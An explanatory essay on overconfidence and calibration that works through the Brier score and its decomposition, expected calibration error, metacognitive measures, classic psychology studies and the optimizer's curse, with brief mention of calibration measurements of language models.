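# Overconfidence and how far to trust a good answer

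## Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Overconfidence is the tendency to overestimate one's chance of being right. Psychologists, meteorologists and computer scientists study it by separating the answer itself from how likely it is to be right. A doctor can name the correct disease and have little idea how often she is right about such cases, while a weather forecaster can be unsure whether it will rain tomorrow and still know fairly precisely how often rain follows a forecast of 30%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the research up to that time, reports that the government astronomer for Western Australia argued as early as 1906 that every weather prediction should come with a number indicating its probability. Researchers now ask for such numbers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

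Take three people who answer the same 100 questions and give a percentage with each answer for the chance that it is right. That percentage is their *confidence*. Each of them gets 70 questions right, so each has an *accuracy*, or share of correct answers, of 70%. Only the percentages differ:

- A says 70% every time.
- B says 95% every time.
- C says 90% on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right, then says 50% on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

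*Calibration* is agreement between how confident a person is and how often she is correct. She is calibrated if, in the long run, about 80% of the answers she holds at 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those she holds at 60%, and so on. Lichtenstein and colleagues explain that a researcher can check this by grouping the answers by confidence, working out the share correct in each group, and plotting that share against confidence. A calibrated person's points fall on the diagonal. A's single point, at 70% confidence and 70% correct, is on the diagonal, and so are both of C's points. B's only point, at 95% confidence and 70% correct, is off it.

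*Overconfidence* is measured as average confidence minus accuracy when the difference is positive. B's is 25 points; A and C have none. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on several sets of questions, with a probability stated for each answer. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, or 9 points of overconfidence. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the figure is best read as a dated example of the measure.

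A and C are both calibrated, but C's answers are far more useful. Suppose an editor has time to check 50 of the 100 answers. With C's list, she checks the 50 marked 50% and catches 25 of the 30 errors. A's list gives her the correct number of errors to expect, but it doesn't help her choose which answers to check, since they all have the same confidence. If she picks 50 at random, she will catch about 15 errors.

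C differs from A in *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. One measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, counting ties as half. A and B score 0.5, which is chance, and C scores about 0.74. A person whose right answers all had higher confidence than their wrong ones would score 1. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) recommend a version of this measure, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, because a person's general boldness or modesty does not affect it. They also warn that people discriminate better on easier tasks, so comparing someone who gets 90% right with someone who gets 60% right partly measures the difficulty of the task. This is why A, B and C all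 have the same accuracy here.

### The Brier score and its parts

In 1950 Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts that responds to calibration and discrimination together. Write *p* for the confidence in an answer, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference over all *N* answers:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

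Lower scores are better. A scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each of the 70 right answers and 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.21. B scores only 0.0025 on a right answer but 0.9025 on a wrong one, and averages 0.2725. C averages 0.09 on the confident half and 0.25 on the doubtful half, for an overall average of 0.17.

Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that this score splits into three parts. His derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives one that anybody can follow with a pencil. It needs two extra sets of percentages for the same answers. For the *recalibrated* set, replace each confidence with the share of correct answers among all those that carried it. For the *base-rate* set, replace every confidence with the overall accuracy. Score all three sets, then add and subtract the same terms:

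issued score = (issued − recalibrated) − (base-rate − recalibrated) + base-rate

The first bracket is the calibration error, the amount a person loses by attaching the wrong numbers to groups of answers. The second is the *resolution*, the amount gained by sorting answers into groups that differ in how often they are right. The last term is the base uncertainty, the score of someone who knows only the overall accuracy.

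Recalibration turns every 95% in B's set into 70%, which makes it identical to the base-rate set, and both score 0.21. B therefore has a calibration error of 0.2725 − 0.21 = 0.0625 and a resolution of zero. Recalibration doesn't change C's set, which still scores 0.17, while the base-rate set scores 0.21. C therefore has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. A's three sets are identical, so its calibration error and resolution are both zero and its score equals the base uncertainty.

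A little algebra turns the brackets into distances on the calibration plot. Take a group of answers that share the confidence *p*, of which a fraction *o* is right. Their average score is *o*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *o*)*p*², and this simplifies to (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). The first piece is the squared gap between confidence and frequency. It disappears when *p* equals *o*, so a person who wants a low score can do no better than to state the chance she actually believes in. The second piece depends only on how the group divides into right and wrong. Adding up the groups, with *n* for the size of each and *ō* for overall accuracy, gives Murphy's formula:

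Brier score = Σ (*n*/*N*)(*p* − *o*)² − Σ (*n*/*N*)(*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

B's calibration error is then 0.25², or 0.0625. C's two groups are each 0.2 from the overall 0.7, so C's resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The base uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone.

The two faults differ in how easily someone else can fix them. Anyone who has B's record can read "95%" as "70%", which makes B as good as A. Relabelling can't turn A into C, because A's list doesn't show which answers are weak.

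Fleming and Lau describe a person whom the repair would help greatly. She gets 60% of a general knowledge test right, and she gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her average confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points. But her discrimination is perfect, so anyone who knew her habits could throw out every error. (Resolution depends on how the outcomes fall into groups, not on the numbers attached to the groups, so by the formula more widely spread ratings could not raise hers further, though Fleming and Lau suggest they would.) The parts of the Brier score are worth checking as well as the total. Her total is 0.262, and saying 60% every time would have improved it to 0.24 but made her answers much less useful to anyone who had seen her record.

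The last term is also easy to misread. In weather forecasting, it measures uncertainty that comes from the climate, which no forecaster can change. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that when people rate their own answers, it reflects how well they pick the right answer, and they suggest calling it "knowledge". But *ō*(1 − *ō*) has the same value at 30% as at 70%. Someone who gets 30% of the questions right and says 30% every time also scores 0.21, the same as A, and someone who gets everything wrong and says 0% every time has a perfect score. A Brier score for confidence in one's own answers therefore has to be reported alongside the accuracy figure, not in place of it.

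### Expected calibration error

Work on language models more often reports a different number, the *expected calibration error* or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. The idea is older than the models, as Lichtenstein and colleagues list a nearly identical measure from 1961, the "mean absolute discrepancy score".

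The ECE is |0.70 − 0.70| = 0 for A and |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25 for B. For C, it is half of |0.90 − 0.90| plus half of |0.50 − 0.50|, which is 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| Calibration error (Brier) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.17 |
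| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The bottom row does not distinguish A from C. Anyone who knows their overall accuracy can get an ECE of zero by giving that figure as their confidence in every answer, so an ECE near zero is no evidence that the confidence figures will help anyone find the errors.

ECE also doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. A fourth person who got 70 right and said 45% every time would have the same ECE as B, 0.25, but would be badly underconfident. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and a minimum age, and to state the chance that the guess would be correct to within a given number of years. They compared that stated chance with the true one from US life tables. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.085 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 0.063, but GPT-4o's average confidence was about 5 points too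 high, while Claude Sonnet 4's was about 4 points too low.

Unlike the ECE, the difference between average confidence and accuracy shows the direction of the error, but opposite errors can cancel out. Someone might say 90% on 50 questions and 50% on the other 50, as C does, but get 35 right in each half. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so their overconfidence is zero, yet every percentage they gave is off by 20 points and the ECE is 0.20. The two figures complement each other, but neither measures discrimination.

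### Three kinds of overconfidence

Outside this kind of arithmetic, people use the word "overconfidence" for several things. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the research literature into three kinds.

*Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than was the case. A student who believes he got five out of ten questions right, but got three, has overestimated his score. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking that one did better than other people, as when a student believes she got the best result in the class but half the class beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, such ranges contain the true value less than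 half the time.

A person can be overprecise about a pessimistic estimate. Michael and colleagues give the example of a student who is convinced she failed an exam that she passed. She underestimates her result and is far too sure of her estimate.

Moore and Healy measured all three kinds of overconfidence at once. They had 82 students each take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, which were easy, medium or very hard. The students divided 100% probability among the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. On average, they overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a question on hard quizzes and underestimated them by 0.22 on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard–easy effect. The pattern reversed when they compared themselves with the other person. After adjusting for real differences in score, they placed themselves 0.48 of a question too high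 on easy quizzes and 1.36 too low on hard ones. In this study, people tended to overestimate their own scores and to overrate themselves against others on different tasks, so evidence that people think they are better than their peers is poor evidence that they overrate their own results.

Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Students assigned an average probability of 90.5% to ranges that contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The rate was 55.1% for predictions made before seeing the quiz and 85.6% for estimates made just after taking it, when students were only a little too sure.

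B's 95% is both overestimation and overprecision, but not overplacement, since B has made no comparison with anybody. When a percentage is attached to a single answer, overestimation and overprecision are the same thing, because being too sure that the answer is right also means rating one's performance on it too highly. Moore and Healy count this overlap as a flaw in the most popular method in the field, which about three quarters of the studies of overestimation used. Asking B at the end of the test how many of the 100 answers were right would separate the two errors. If B says 95, B has overestimated the score by 25, but if B says 70, B has not overestimated the total, even though every separate percentage was too high. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for language models have the same ambiguity.

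### Why one answer cannot show calibration

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so the share correct is 100% or 0%, and any confidence between the two will differ from it. A is perfectly calibrated, with 70% confidence and 70% of answers correct, but calculating the gap separately for each answer would give 30 points for every right one and 70 for every wrong one, or 42 points on average. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.7 to a proposition that proves false. This doesn't show that the assessment was faulty, because three in ten such propositions should be false. But if the same person assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, the person is poorly calibrated. The one exception is complete certainty. A perfectly calibrated person is never wrong when 100% confident,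 so one wrong answer at that level is enough to show miscalibration, although one right answer is not enough to show good calibration.

A single answer can also make the worse scorer look better. Suppose A and B are both right on the same 70 of 100 questions. B has the better Brier score on each of those 70, 0.0025 against 0.09, and A scores better only on the 30 that both get wrong. Someone who sees one random question and its outcome will therefore see B score better 70% of the time.

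Asking many people the same single question does not show how well calibrated they are. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Most people who wrongly answer Ireland will look overconfident, but that result may reflect the choice of question more than the people.

Small faults take a much longer record to detect than large ones. Ten answers may be enough to expose B, because a person who really was right 95% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right only about once in ninety tries. Over 100 answers, chance alone typically moves A's share correct by four or five points. In C's doubtful half, which has only 50 answers, it moves the share by about seven. C's scores of exactly 45 and 25 were chosen to keep the example simple, and a real person with C's abilities would seldom get both.

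Short records also exaggerate how good a person's forecasts could become after recalibration. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that this happens when an analyst computes the split into calibration error and resolution from a limited sample. As an extreme example, if A had written a slightly different percentage each time, such as 69.8%, 70.1% and 70.3%, without meaning anything by the differences, every group would hold one answer. Recalibration would then turn each percentage into 0% or 100% after the fact, and A's resolution would come out at the full 0.21, as if A had known all along which 30 answers were wrong. Siegert notes the same problem whenever there are nearly as many distinct percentages as answers. Analysts avoid it by pooling neighbouring percentages into bins, but each bin then needs enough answers.

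## Why finding an answer and judging it come apart

A person can choose an answer just by knowing which one the evidence favors, but to judge how likely that answer is to be right, she also needs to know how reliable the evidence is.

A simple laboratory task shows exactly how finding an answer differs from judging it. A faint spot flashes in the upper or lower half of a screen, equally often in each, and a person says which half it was in. *Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, represents her impression as a number that is the sum of a signal and random noise. Suppose the numbers average +1 for upper spots and −1 for lower spots, and the noise has a standard deviation *s*. She answers "upper" whenever the number *x* is above zero. By Bayes' rule, the odds that "upper" is correct are e^(2*x*/*s*²) to 1.

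If *x* is +1 and *s* is 1, "upper" has an 88% chance of being correct. If *s* is 2, the chance is only 62%. She gives the same answer either way and doesn't need to know how noisy her eyesight is to do so, but without knowing that, she couldn't say how likely her answer is to be correct.

### First-order and second-order performance

Psychologists call performance on the question itself *first-order* (or type 1) performance. *Second-order* (or type 2) performance is another name for discrimination.

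The usual measure of first-order performance is *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the two average signals divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, when *s* is 1, *d′* is 2 and the person answers 84% of the flashes correctly. When *s* is 2, *d′* is 1 and she answers 69% correctly.

Second-order performance is harder to measure fairly because discrimination tends to improve as the task gets easier. Maniscalco and Lau devised a measure called *meta-d′* to deal with this. It starts from an ideal judge, who bases her confidence on all the evidence behind her answer. For such a judge, d′ determines how well confidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones. A real person's meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to separate them as well as that person does. The ratio meta-d′/d′ shows how much of the evidence behind the person's answers is reflected in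 their confidence.

For example, a person with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4 has a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.7. She answers 84% of the questions correctly, but her confidence ratings separate her right answers from her wrong ones only as well as those of an ideal judge who answers 76% correctly. Fleming and Lau interpret this ratio to mean that 30% of the evidence is lost between the decision and the confidence rating.

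Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, analysed the Confidence Database, a shared collection that then held 145 data sets. Among participants who had given at least 400 answers and performed clearly above chance, the median ratio was about 0.8, so most people lose some information when they judge their answers. Individual ratios are much less reliable. Even with that many answers, 2.4% of participants had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5, which Guggenmos considers unrealistic. He also found that the ratio falls slightly as d′ rises, so it doesn't completely remove the effect of difficulty.

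The ratio measures discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), not calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy). Judging an answer can therefore go wrong because some of the evidence doesn't reach the confidence rating, or because the person misjudges how strong the evidence is.

### Good answers without insight

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can leave a person blind in part of the visual field. Some of these patients can still guess correctly where an object is in the blind part far more often than expected by chance, a condition called *blindsight*. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) describes patients who do such a task reasonably well but cannot tell whether they were right on any given trial.

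This case challenges the view that a person who can answer well must also have some idea when she has done so, but it doesn't involve overconfidence. Imagine a patient who guesses correctly between two locations 75% of the time but feels she is tossing a coin, so she gives every guess 50% confidence. She is underconfident by 25 points. Saying 75% every time would correct that, but it wouldn't tell her which guesses were wrong.

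The lack of insight isn't always complete. Fleming and Lau mention patients who have a "hunch" that something is there without any experience of seeing it, and such hunches can raise second-order performance above chance. They also cite an experiment by Kolb and Braun in which people with normal vision located a target but showed almost no second-order performance, though they note that the finding has been difficult to replicate. A nearly complete separation may therefore require a brain injury. The ratio of 0.8 in the Confidence Database suggests a much milder separation in everyone else.

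### Do both tasks use the same evidence?

A sceptic could say that finding an answer and judging it are one task in a healthy person. In the spot example, the answer depends on whether *x* is above zero, and confidence depends on how far *x* is from zero. Because both depend on *x*, anyone who gets better at answering should also get better at judging their answers.

Fleming and Lau point out that a person who answers at chance level can't tell her correct answers from her wrong ones, because the correct ones are lucky guesses. The evidence that answers and confidence share may also explain part of Kruger and Dunning's famous finding that the worst performers on several tests overestimated themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning concluded that incompetence leaves people unable to notice it. But weak performers have noisier evidence, so Fleming and Lau would expect noisier ratings from them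 even if no information were lost between answer and confidence. A single self-rating at the end of a test can't show which explanation is correct.

The objection is right that the evidence for an answer limits how well an ideal judge could rate it. But real people may not reach that limit, and they may have other information to go on. Fleming showed with simulated answers that evidence can get lost. He set d′ at 2 and added noise to the signal behind the confidence rating but not the decision. Accuracy stayed the same, but the ratio dropped to about 0.64.

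People can also gain evidence after they answer. A typist who feels her finger slip knows at once that she hit the wrong key. According to Fleming, meta-d′ can exceed d′ when people have hunches, further process what they saw, or know about other influences on their performance.

Finally, a person may use overlapping evidence differently when finding an answer and when judging it. Fleming and Lau describe a model by Jang and colleagues that draws two samples of evidence for each question, one for the answer and one for the confidence. If the samples are highly correlated, confidence follows accuracy closely, much as the sceptic expects. If they are not, a person can be sure of a bad answer or doubt a good one. Someone may also weigh the reasons on both sides to reach an answer, then rely mostly on the reasons in its favour to decide how sure she is. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff studied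 this habit in 1980.

I think of none of this as requiring a separate organ of judgement.

### More information, more confidence

Stuart Oskamp's *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965) is the classic demonstration that confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. His 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and six undergraduates. They read the real case history of a young man, whom Oskamp called Joseph Kidd, in four parts. The first part gave a few lines about his background, and the others covered his childhood, his school and college years, and his later life up to the age of 29. After each part, the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes and stated how confident they were in each answer. Each question had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

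| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.0% | 23.0% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Average confidence | 33.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% | 52.8% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 7.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 25.0 |

The small changes in accuracy were not statistically significant. Confidence rose at every stage, and by the end the judges expected to be right about twice as often as they were.

The study used one case and 25 questions, most of which the judges could hardly answer, so the 25 points are weak evidence of how overconfident clinicians are in general. The increase in the judges' confidence is more informative. Even if overconfidence is partly a statistical artefact, as some critics argue, an unlucky choice of questions can't easily explain why the same people became so much surer of their answers to the same questions.

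Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found a less extreme form of the same tendency in three studies, with confidence increasing more than accuracy. In one study, described in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), people who knew a lot about college football predicted the results of games from statistics, without knowing which teams were playing. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. A tenth statistic may overlap with the first nine, or people may be unable to combine it with them, but it still feels like another reason to be confident.

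Extra information can make predictions worse. In a betting experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans earned less money when they knew the teams' names, yet they still believed the names helped.

More information doesn't always lead to overconfidence. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of forecasters became more accurate as news came in, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. The organisers had designed the tournament to improve forecasts, and the news was often directly relevant to what they were forecasting. Oskamp's judges, by contrast, were reading about a man's childhood to guess his later attitudes, and had no feedback from which they could learn that it wasn't helping.

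### Strong evidence and reliable evidence

Griffin and Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people pay too much attention to the *strength* of evidence and too little to its *weight*. In their example of a letter of recommendation, strength is how positive the letter is, and weight depends on how well the writer knows the candidate and whether she praises everybody.

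They tested this with a problem that has an exact solution. Participants imagined a spinning coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing whether that side was heads or tails. They saw the results of some spins and gave their confidence that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in 17 spins both leave three more heads than tails, so both give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%.

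The participants were much more confident after three heads out of three than after a longer series of spins with 59% heads. The proportion of heads is the strength of the evidence, and the number of spins is its weight. People tended to be overconfident when a few spins gave a lopsided result, and underconfident when many spins gave a nearly balanced one.

The proportion of heads is enough to choose an answer here. Anyone who sees more heads than tails should say that the coin favours heads, however many spins there were. So a person who ignores the number of spins can give the best possible answer every time and still be badly wrong about how confident to be.

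Griffin and Tversky used the same idea to explain the hard–easy effect. Hard questions often give people vivid but unreliable impressions, while the evidence on easy ones can be unimpressive piece by piece but reliable in total. They also asked people which of two American states had the higher high-school graduation rate, and which had seen the larger change in voter turnout. People did about equally badly on both questions but were more confident about graduation rates. Most people have some impression of how educated a state is, but few have any impression of how its turnout has changed.

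A coin problem with a known bias is simpler than almost any problem in ordinary life, where no formula gives the correct weight. The experiment shows that people neglect the weight of evidence even when it is printed in front of them, but not how large the resulting error will be for, say, a doctor who has seen many similar patients.

### Consistency and ease

People rarely have a record of how reliable their thoughts on a subject are. In *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012), Asher Koriat proposed that they rely instead on how much those thoughts agree. In his model, a person choosing between two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory, each favouring one answer. She chooses the answer that most of them favour, and her confidence depends on the size of the majority.

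Suppose someone draws seven considerations from memory to decide whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. If 70% of the relevant thoughts she could recall favour Canberra, she will choose it 87% of the time, and an average of 5.2 of the seven considerations will support that choice. When an unusual sample leads her to choose Sydney, an average of only about 4.3 will support it, so she will rightly be more confident when she is correct.

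The percentages could also be reversed, with 70% of her thoughts pointing to Sydney because it is bigger and more famous. She would then choose Sydney 87% of the time, with an average of 5.2 considerations supporting it. She would feel less sure the other 13% of the time, when she gets the answer right. Koriat found this pattern in his experiments. People who chose the more popular answer to a question were more confident, whether that answer was right or wrong.

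The model also predicts that people answer faster when their considerations agree, so speed and confidence should go together. How easily an answer comes to mind can also affect confidence for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (1993), Kelley and Lindsay had people read lists of words before a general knowledge test. Some words were correct answers, and others were plausible wrong ones. Reading a wrong answer made people more likely to give it, quicker to do so and more confident that it was right.

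When most of what a person has learned about a subject is true, agreement and ease usually accompany correct answers. They mislead her when the considerations share a source of error. For example, seven thoughts that all come from Sydney's fame are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a judge with none of these habits can overrate the answer she chooses, simply because she chose it from several. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens when someone rates several options, picks the highest-rated one and takes its rating at face value.

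Say an employer rates 20 job candidates whose merits are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each rating is the candidate's merit plus an independent error, also normal with a variance of 1. The errors average zero, so the employer doesn't tend to overrate or underrate any particular candidate.

The ratings have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top rating will be about 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 above average. Merit and error vary equally and contribute to the rating in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of that figure, and the top-rated candidate's true merit is about 1.32 above average.

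The search has worked well. A candidate picked at random would be worth 0 on this scale, and an employer who could see merit directly would get 1.87. But if the employer believes her own rating, she expects twice as much as she will get. An error in a candidate's favour helps that candidate come top, so the winner's rating tends to be too high even though the errors average zero over all the candidates.

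The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. When all the options are equally good, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about 2 with 30, according to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in their simulation of three options with evenly spaced true values. When the gaps are one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. When the gaps are two standard deviations, she picks the best option 92% of the time and still overrates her choice by 0.21 on average.

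The same arithmetic applies when someone thinks of several explanations and keeps the most convincing one, as long as luck partly determines how convincing each one seems.

### Correcting a rating by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each rating towards what the judge would have expected before seeing it, an adjustment known as *shrinkage*. With *m* for that prior expectation:

revised rating = *m* + *α* × (rating − *m*)

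*α* = variance of merit / (variance of merit + variance of error)

For the 20 candidates, *α* is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so the top rating of 2.64 becomes 1.32. Every other rating also moves halfway towards the average, so the order stays the same and the employer hires the same person but expects less of her.

If the assumptions hold, choosing the highest revised rating adds no further bias, because the revised ratings are correct on average for candidates with a given rating, which the employer knows. The original ratings are correct on average for candidates of a given merit, which she doesn't know. This difference answers a commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, who objected that the revision only produces a new set of estimates, which should suffer from the same problem. The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, since a long list matters only because it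 tends to produce a higher top rating.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal checked this by simulating a charity evaluator who compares 30 projects. The standard deviation was 100 lives saved per million dollars for the true effects and 50 for the errors. Over 10,000 runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. After shrinkage with *α* = 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the top project as to overestimate it.

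Shrinkage can also change which project the evaluator chooses when some estimates are noisier than others. In another simulation, titotal gave half of the projects errors with a standard deviation of 200. These projects were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Their *α* is only 0.2, so one of them needs an estimate four times as high to match a project with smaller errors. With this correction, the evaluator chose from the less noisy group 90% of the time and picked the better of the two groups' leading projects in 75% of runs.

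These results depend on a sensible prior expectation and the variances of merit and error. A real judge has to guess these, since she only sees ratings that combine merit and error. Rating every candidate twice can help to separate the two, because independent errors will differ between the ratings and merit will not, but any mistake that both ratings share will still look like merit. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate such variances from the whole set of options.

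The simple formula also assumes independent errors and normal distributions. If every rating is too high by the same amount, the order doesn't change and the winner's curse is smaller, although all the ratings are wrong. Shrinkage that ignores this correlation between errors will then overcorrect for selection. Extreme errors make the curse worse if they are more common than a normal distribution predicts, whereas a few truly outstanding options make it milder. Some methods may tolerate departures from their assumptions. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong.

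Someone judging an estimate can also correct for the same luck twice. The charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because most of the evidence for higher incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal thinks applying a full correction for the optimizer's curse on top of that would be a mistake, and warns that a badly estimated correction could make the ratings worse.

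## Whether overconfidence is irrational

Ignoring how many spins of a coin one has seen is a mistake in reasoning. Most research on overconfidence, however, compares people's confidence with their accuracy and doesn't observe their reasoning. Many psychologists have taken a gap between confidence and accuracy as proof that people reason badly. Since the early 1990s, other researchers have argued that the gap can appear even when nobody has reasoned badly.

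In the standard test, a person chooses between two answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and gives a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to the hard–easy effect in such tests, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the turning point at about 75% correct. Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models.

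Also in 1977, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein examined answers that people called certain. Too many of these answers were wrong, across several question formats, yet people trusted their ratings enough to stake money on them. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) reported an experiment in which 80 German students were right on only 72% of the general knowledge answers they marked as 100% certain.

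### From a gap to a fault

The philosopher Kevin Dorst examined the step from data like these to a verdict on people's reasoning. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, reports that 200 people who compared the populations of American cities, such as Denver and Phoenix, had an average confidence of 75% and got 45% right. The usual inference from such a result runs as follows:

1. People's average confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are right.
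2. The share that are right shows roughly how confident their evidence entitled them to be.
3. Therefore, people are more confident than their evidence entitles them to be.

The data establish only the argument's first premise. Dorst knows of no calibration study that distinguishes rational confidence from accuracy or states when one is a good guide to the other. Yet psychologists do conclude that overconfidence is irrational. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1996 that their disagreement with Gigerenzer was about norms, because they thought people's probabilities should be calibrated and he seemed unwilling to apply that standard.

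A coherent person must expect to be calibrated, which makes it tempting to link being right with being rational. If she is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, she expects 80 to be right. But someone else who knows that her textbook was out of date may expect her to do worse, however well she reasons.

The inference also assumes that the percentages people write down match their actual confidence, and that the test questions are a fair sample of what they know.

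### Noise in the ratings

Random error can make a judge with no overall bias look overconfident. Suppose she answers 1,000 questions, with a 60% chance of being right on half of them and a 90% chance on the other half. Four times in five she states her true chance of being right, and the rest of the time she states the other figure.

| | Reported as 60% | Reported as 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions with a 60% chance | 400 (240 right) | 100 (60 right) |
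| 500 questions with a 90% chance | 100 (90 right) | 400 (360 right) |
| Share right | 66% | 84% |

Suppose someone answers 1,000 questions with an average confidence of 75% and gets 750 right. Overall, she is neither overconfident nor underconfident. But the answers she gives with 90% confidence are right only 84% of the time, and those she gives with 60% confidence are right 66% of the time.

The rows of the table also show a hard–easy effect. On the harder questions, her average report is 66% and her accuracy is 60%, so she looks overconfident by six points. On the easier ones, her average report is 84% and her accuracy is 90%, so she looks underconfident by six points.

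In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used noise to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions. Researchers who sorted judgments by objective probability generally found underconfidence, while those who sorted them by stated confidence found overconfidence. The judge in the table shows both patterns. Questions with a 90% chance of success get an average report of 84%, and questions reported at 90% succeed 84% of the time.

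The ends of the scale add to the effect, because on a scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only err upwards and someone who is certain can only err downwards. Juslin and colleagues estimated the noise from their laboratory's data. That much noise would by itself produce six points of overconfidence on a set where people get half the answers right, and six points of underconfidence where they get them all right.

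Luck produces a hard–easy effect in another way, because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy. Four groups of people might all have a true accuracy and a confidence of 75%, but by chance two groups score 80% on the test and two score 70%. The lucky groups look underconfident by five points and the unlucky ones look overconfident by five, so a graph of overconfidence against accuracy slopes downwards even though the groups don't differ. Klayman and colleagues avoided this problem by using some of the questions to measure how hard a topic was and the others to measure overconfidence, so that the same luck couldn't affect both figures.

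Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for both problems. Before the corrections, a set that was ten points harder had about six points more overconfidence. Afterwards, the difference was two points and no longer statistically significant. They advise caution about the exact figure because each correction rests on assumptions and the errors may accumulate.

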